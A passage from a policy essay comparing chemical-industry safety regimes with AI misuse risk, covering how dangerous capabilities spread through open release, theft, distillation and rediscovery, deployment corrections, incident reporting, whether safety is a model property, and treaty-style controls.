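Prices fall fastest just after a model first reaches a given score, at a rate equivalent to 75-fold a year. Two years later the rate is 4.7-fold a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies may briefly charge extra for a new level of performance, so part of the early fall may come from competition instead of better technology. But a fall of this size is hard to explain without more efficient models, and better methods usually make training cheaper too. If training costs fell by two-thirds every year (the invented rate used earlier for compute), a $500 million model would cost about $6 million four years later. Many more organisations could then afford to train one, even if the first developer had kept its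 own weights secure.

Every copy also becomes more dangerous as it gets cheaper to use. If the price falls 13-fold each year, an attack attempt that costs $1,000 today would cost about $77 in a year and $6 in two, so a person with a fixed budget could make many more attempts.

### Siting, shutdown and recall

Chemical companies reduce the harm from a release by building plants away from neighbours, shutting the plant down, and helping emergency services evacuate people. If a dangerous product has left the factory, the company can recall it by batch number and count the drums that come back. Each way of copying a dangerous AI capability weakens these measures differently.

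| Route | Siting | Shutdown | Recall | Emergency response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open release | Nobody knows where all the copies are | Each holder decides | The developer can remove the download page but not the copies | Responders have no list of holders, so they have to protect likely targets |
| Theft | Security matters until the first copy leaves | Closing the service stops customers but not the thief | Works only if the police find the thief before the file spreads | Responders may have a suspect and a few hours |
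| Distillation | The original's location makes no difference | Suspending accounts stops further copying | The new model belongs to its maker | Logs may show what the copy could have learned |
| Rediscovery | Each new developer has a site its government could inspect | Each developer can stop only its own model | The first developer has nothing to recall | Warnings must reach every developer and government concerned |

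After a model is released openly, or stolen and widely copied, the authorities can say that an attack has ended but not that the emergency is over, because someone could use the same model for another attack next year.

The table also shows why developers and regulators should treat the four routes as separate problems. Securing a model's weights helps against theft but not against the other three routes, such as a decision to publish. Limits on accounts can slow distillation but not a rival's own research.

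### While the model stays on its developer's servers

A developer that hosts its own model can change or withdraw it for every customer, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, gave an early account of how to do this. They listed five kinds of correction:

- restricting particular users
- limiting how often people can use the model
- removing features or filtering answers
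- prohibiting certain uses
- shutting the model down

The range matters because a company that can only choose between full service and none will hesitate to act. In one of the paper's fictional cases, a developer lets customers send more requests per hour, which makes it practical to run the model as an agent, and start-ups quickly build products on it. Journalists then discover that political groups are using such agents to destabilise a small country's government. The developer's security team follows a prewritten plan and restores the old limit, except for approved customers such as emergency services. It tells the authorities and other developers, and lifts the limit months later after finding the people responsible and adding protections.

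The response works only because the developer had prepared for it. O'Brien and colleagues divide the work into preparation, monitoring, execution and recovery, and much of the preparation is administrative. Someone must have the authority to act, and customers' contracts must allow the company to cut them off. Hospitals and power companies also need something to fall back on, because withdrawing a model they depend on could itself cause an accident. The safety frameworks have superseded parts of the proposal, but its main condition still holds. It excludes openly released models because its restrictions are "largely unenforceable" for them.

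China's national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) applies the country's four phases of emergency management, from prevention to reconstruction, to advanced models. During an emergency, the developer would restrict access, including for its own staff, and call in outside experts it had already approved. Companies that rent out computing power would cut off the hardware a rogue model was using to spread. Afterwards, everyone would rehearse the same incident so that staff remembered what to do.

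Cutting off access to hardware is one of the few measures that could also work against stolen weights. It would help if the thief rented chips from a company that checks its customers and responds to the authorities, but not if the thief owned the chips or rented them in a country that refused to cooperate.

When a developer can't switch a system off, the authorities can still act on the people who use it. Early in 2026, many Chinese companies and local governments adopted OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent. Zhang and colleagues report that officials warned it might delete emails and important business data, and restricted its use in government agencies and state-owned companies. The restriction was a reasonable way to prevent accidents, since those organisations didn't want to lose their data, but it would have done little to stop anyone who wanted to use the agent for an attack.

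A leaked file can also spread widely before a developer has to report the leak. California requires developers to report an incident within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The European code of practice allows two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five to report a serious cybersecurity breach. A plant manager with a chlorine leak would call the fire brigade at once, and the gas would be gone long before the shortest of these deadlines. In the invented example above, a leaked file could reach more than a thousand people within 24 hours.

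Few organisations have practised working together at that speed. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that developers' policies concentrate on preventing incidents and neglect what happens when prevention fails. Companies spend too little on emergency arrangements because each bears the whole cost of its own, while the benefit goes to everyone. Borrowing from nuclear safety and pandemic preparedness, Mengesha proposes advance commitments, shared procedures and permanent forums for coordination.

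### Harm that depends on somebody else

A chemical company can count the people who live downwind of its tank, but an AI developer can't make an equivalent count because the harm depends on who uses the model, what tools they connect to it and whom they attack. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, describe this as a difference between two traditions. Safety engineers usually assess a system in the setting where people will use it, such as a self-driving car on particular roads at particular speeds. Work on advanced AI mostly examines the model before anyone has decided what to use it for.

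Suppose a model can break into any server that has a certain flaw, and that 100,000 servers have it. A month later the owners have repaired 99 per cent of them. The model has not changed, so the hazard is the same, but it now threatens 1,000 servers. All of the reduction in risk came from people who may never have heard of the developer. (These figures are also invented.)

In March 2024, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor drew the strong conclusion from this kind of reasoning that safety is not a property of an AI model. AI Snake Oil's *AI safety is not a model property* gives the example of phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into opening a harmful link. The email itself may look like an ordinary request to finish a task by Friday. The harm comes from the page behind the link, which the model never sees, so a model could refuse to write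 phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all.

Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want most defences against misuse to be outside the model, where attackers use its output. Email scanners and lists of harmful sites protect people whether a criminal or a machine wrote the message. Narayanan and Kapoor would also judge a release by how much risk it adds beyond what people can already do, and use tests on models mainly as early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do. They accept that some material, such as sexual images of children, is harmful however it is used, and that developers should train their models to refuse to make it.

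The argument is convincing for phishing but weaker for specialised knowledge. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that a model would have to refuse to help with any bioengineering to be sure of not helping a bioterrorist. That holds if the developer needs certainty, but the data filtering experiments suggest that developers can remove some dangerous knowledge while giving up much less than that. Their 2024 judgement that open models added little risk in finding software flaws has also become harder to defend. In April 2026 AISI recorded some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since it began testing, and open-weight models have been only months behind.

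A short reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, accepts many of their points but rejects the general rule. It argues that some protections belong in the model and others in the surrounding system or the place of use, and that choosing between them takes judgement in each case. Chemical engineers make a similar choice when they decide whether to change a process, add a valve or move the control room.

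Kapoor and Narayanan have since extended their argument from defences around particular systems to society as a whole. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announced a new research organisation in November. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available, so relying on keeping such models in a few hands would be unwise. They favour many kinds of defence, and say that resilience, society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, is now the most neglected and "must become central". Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, published by RAND, also argues for making resilience a core part of national AI strategy.

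Of these defences, only resilience works against all four routes, because a repaired server is safe from both stolen and independently developed models. But resilience is difficult to pay for, and Mengesha's point about incentives applies even more strongly here, since the costs fall on hospitals, water companies and small businesses that had no part in building the model.

Control at the source is still well worth keeping, because the first developer decides when a new capability leaves its servers. AISI describes the lag before open-weight models catch up as preparation time. If defenders can use the strongest closed models first, they can find and repair flaws before everyone else has the same ability. If they halved the number of vulnerable systems every month (an invented rate), a four-month lag would leave one system in 16 vulnerable, and a seven-month lag would leave one in 128. The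 three extra months of control would reduce the number of targets eightfold.

A delay of a few months helps defenders far less in biology than in software. A company can install a software update overnight, but vaccines, better ventilation in buildings and stocks of protective equipment can take years. A developer therefore has more reason to withhold a model that gives serious help with biological weapons than one that finds software flaws, even if both would eventually have open-weight equivalents. Defenders also have to use the delay to prepare. If a company keeps a capable model secret and doesn't tell them about it, the only benefit to outsiders is the lack of an immediate attack.

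### Precursors, guards and the Chemical Weapons Convention

The chemical rules against deliberate harm are separate from process safety and are a closer match for AI misuse, but they also depend heavily on physical goods.

Precursor controls restrict the ingredients of a weapon. The European Union, for example, doesn't allow members of the public to buy certain ingredients of home-made explosives, such as concentrated hydrogen peroxide, without a licence from their country. Sellers must report suspicious purchases within 24 hours. This works because making a bomb uses up the ingredients, so each new bomb requires another purchase, which gives a seller another chance to notice.

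Advanced chips are the usual candidate for an AI precursor. Hatz describes several proposals that would treat chips somewhat like uranium and plutonium under nuclear treaties, by restricting supplies to countries that reject common rules. Chips are bulky, expensive and made by few companies, which makes them easier to control. But a chip isn't used up, so a buyer who gets past the controls once can train and run models on it for years. Some buyers may already be getting past them, since Kratsios also alleged that Moonshot had access to Nvidia chips covered by American export restrictions. As the price of running a capable model falls, fewer chips are enough to run one.

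Ordinary precursor controls may do more good at the other end of the process, when someone tries to make a weapon with a model's help. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that somebody who wants to make a biological weapon still has to obtain materials, grow the organism without becoming infected, and spread it. A model can explain these steps but can't supply the materials, so laws on chemical ingredients and checks on who orders synthetic DNA still protect people after the model has spread. A cyberattack requires little more than a computer and a network connection, so there is no similar place to intervene.

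Site security rules deal with theft and sabotage. The American chemical industry added a Security Code to Responsible Care after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Von Knebel explains that the code covers insiders as well as outsiders, and the whole supply chain as well as the plant. Companies assess how vulnerable each site is, place it in one of four tiers and protect the higher tiers more strongly. AI developers could adopt most of this unchanged. The LLaMA and Mistral leaks show why the supply chain matters, since in each case someone the developer or its customer had trusted leaked the file.

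The comparison is limited because thefts of chemicals and of model weights have different consequences. A thief who steals chlorine needs a lorry, which the police can look for, and the amount stolen limits the harm. Weights can be copied, so there may be nothing missing and no such limit on the harm. A security standard that is good enough for a chemical depot, where an occasional theft is serious but bounded, could therefore be much too weak for the most dangerous models.

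The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, goes further by banning a whole class of weapon in 193 countries. To handle dual use, it defines any toxic chemical as a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and holds a type and amount that fit that purpose. Chlorine is therefore legal at a waterworks but counts as a weapon in a bomb. An AI agreement could use the same approach, which avoids having to decide whether a model is harmful in itself.

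In practice, however, inspectors rely on amounts. A country may hold no more than one tonne in total of the chemicals in the treaty's most dangerous category. Factories that make more than set quantities of less dangerous chemicals must declare their production and accept inspections. In 2023 the inspectors confirmed that the United States had destroyed the last of the world's declared stockpiles, which had totalled about 72,000 tonnes. They could weigh the material and watch its destruction. If a government deleted a model in front of inspectors, they would have no way to know whether it had kept a copy.

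Even for chemicals, the treaty works less well where the material is common. Chlorine is not on the treaty's lists, and every modern country needs it. Investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that Syria's air force used it as a weapon after Syria had joined the treaty. A general AI model has even more legitimate uses than chlorine.

Politics could stop an AI agreement before verification becomes an issue. Hatz recounts the failure of the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put dangerous nuclear work under international control. The Soviet Union saw it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Countries behind in AI could see limits proposed by the leading countries the same way.

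If governments did agree, inspectors could best check compliance during training, before there is a finished file to copy. Training the largest models still requires data centres that are hard to hide, but inspections, like compute thresholds, become less effective as training gets cheaper.
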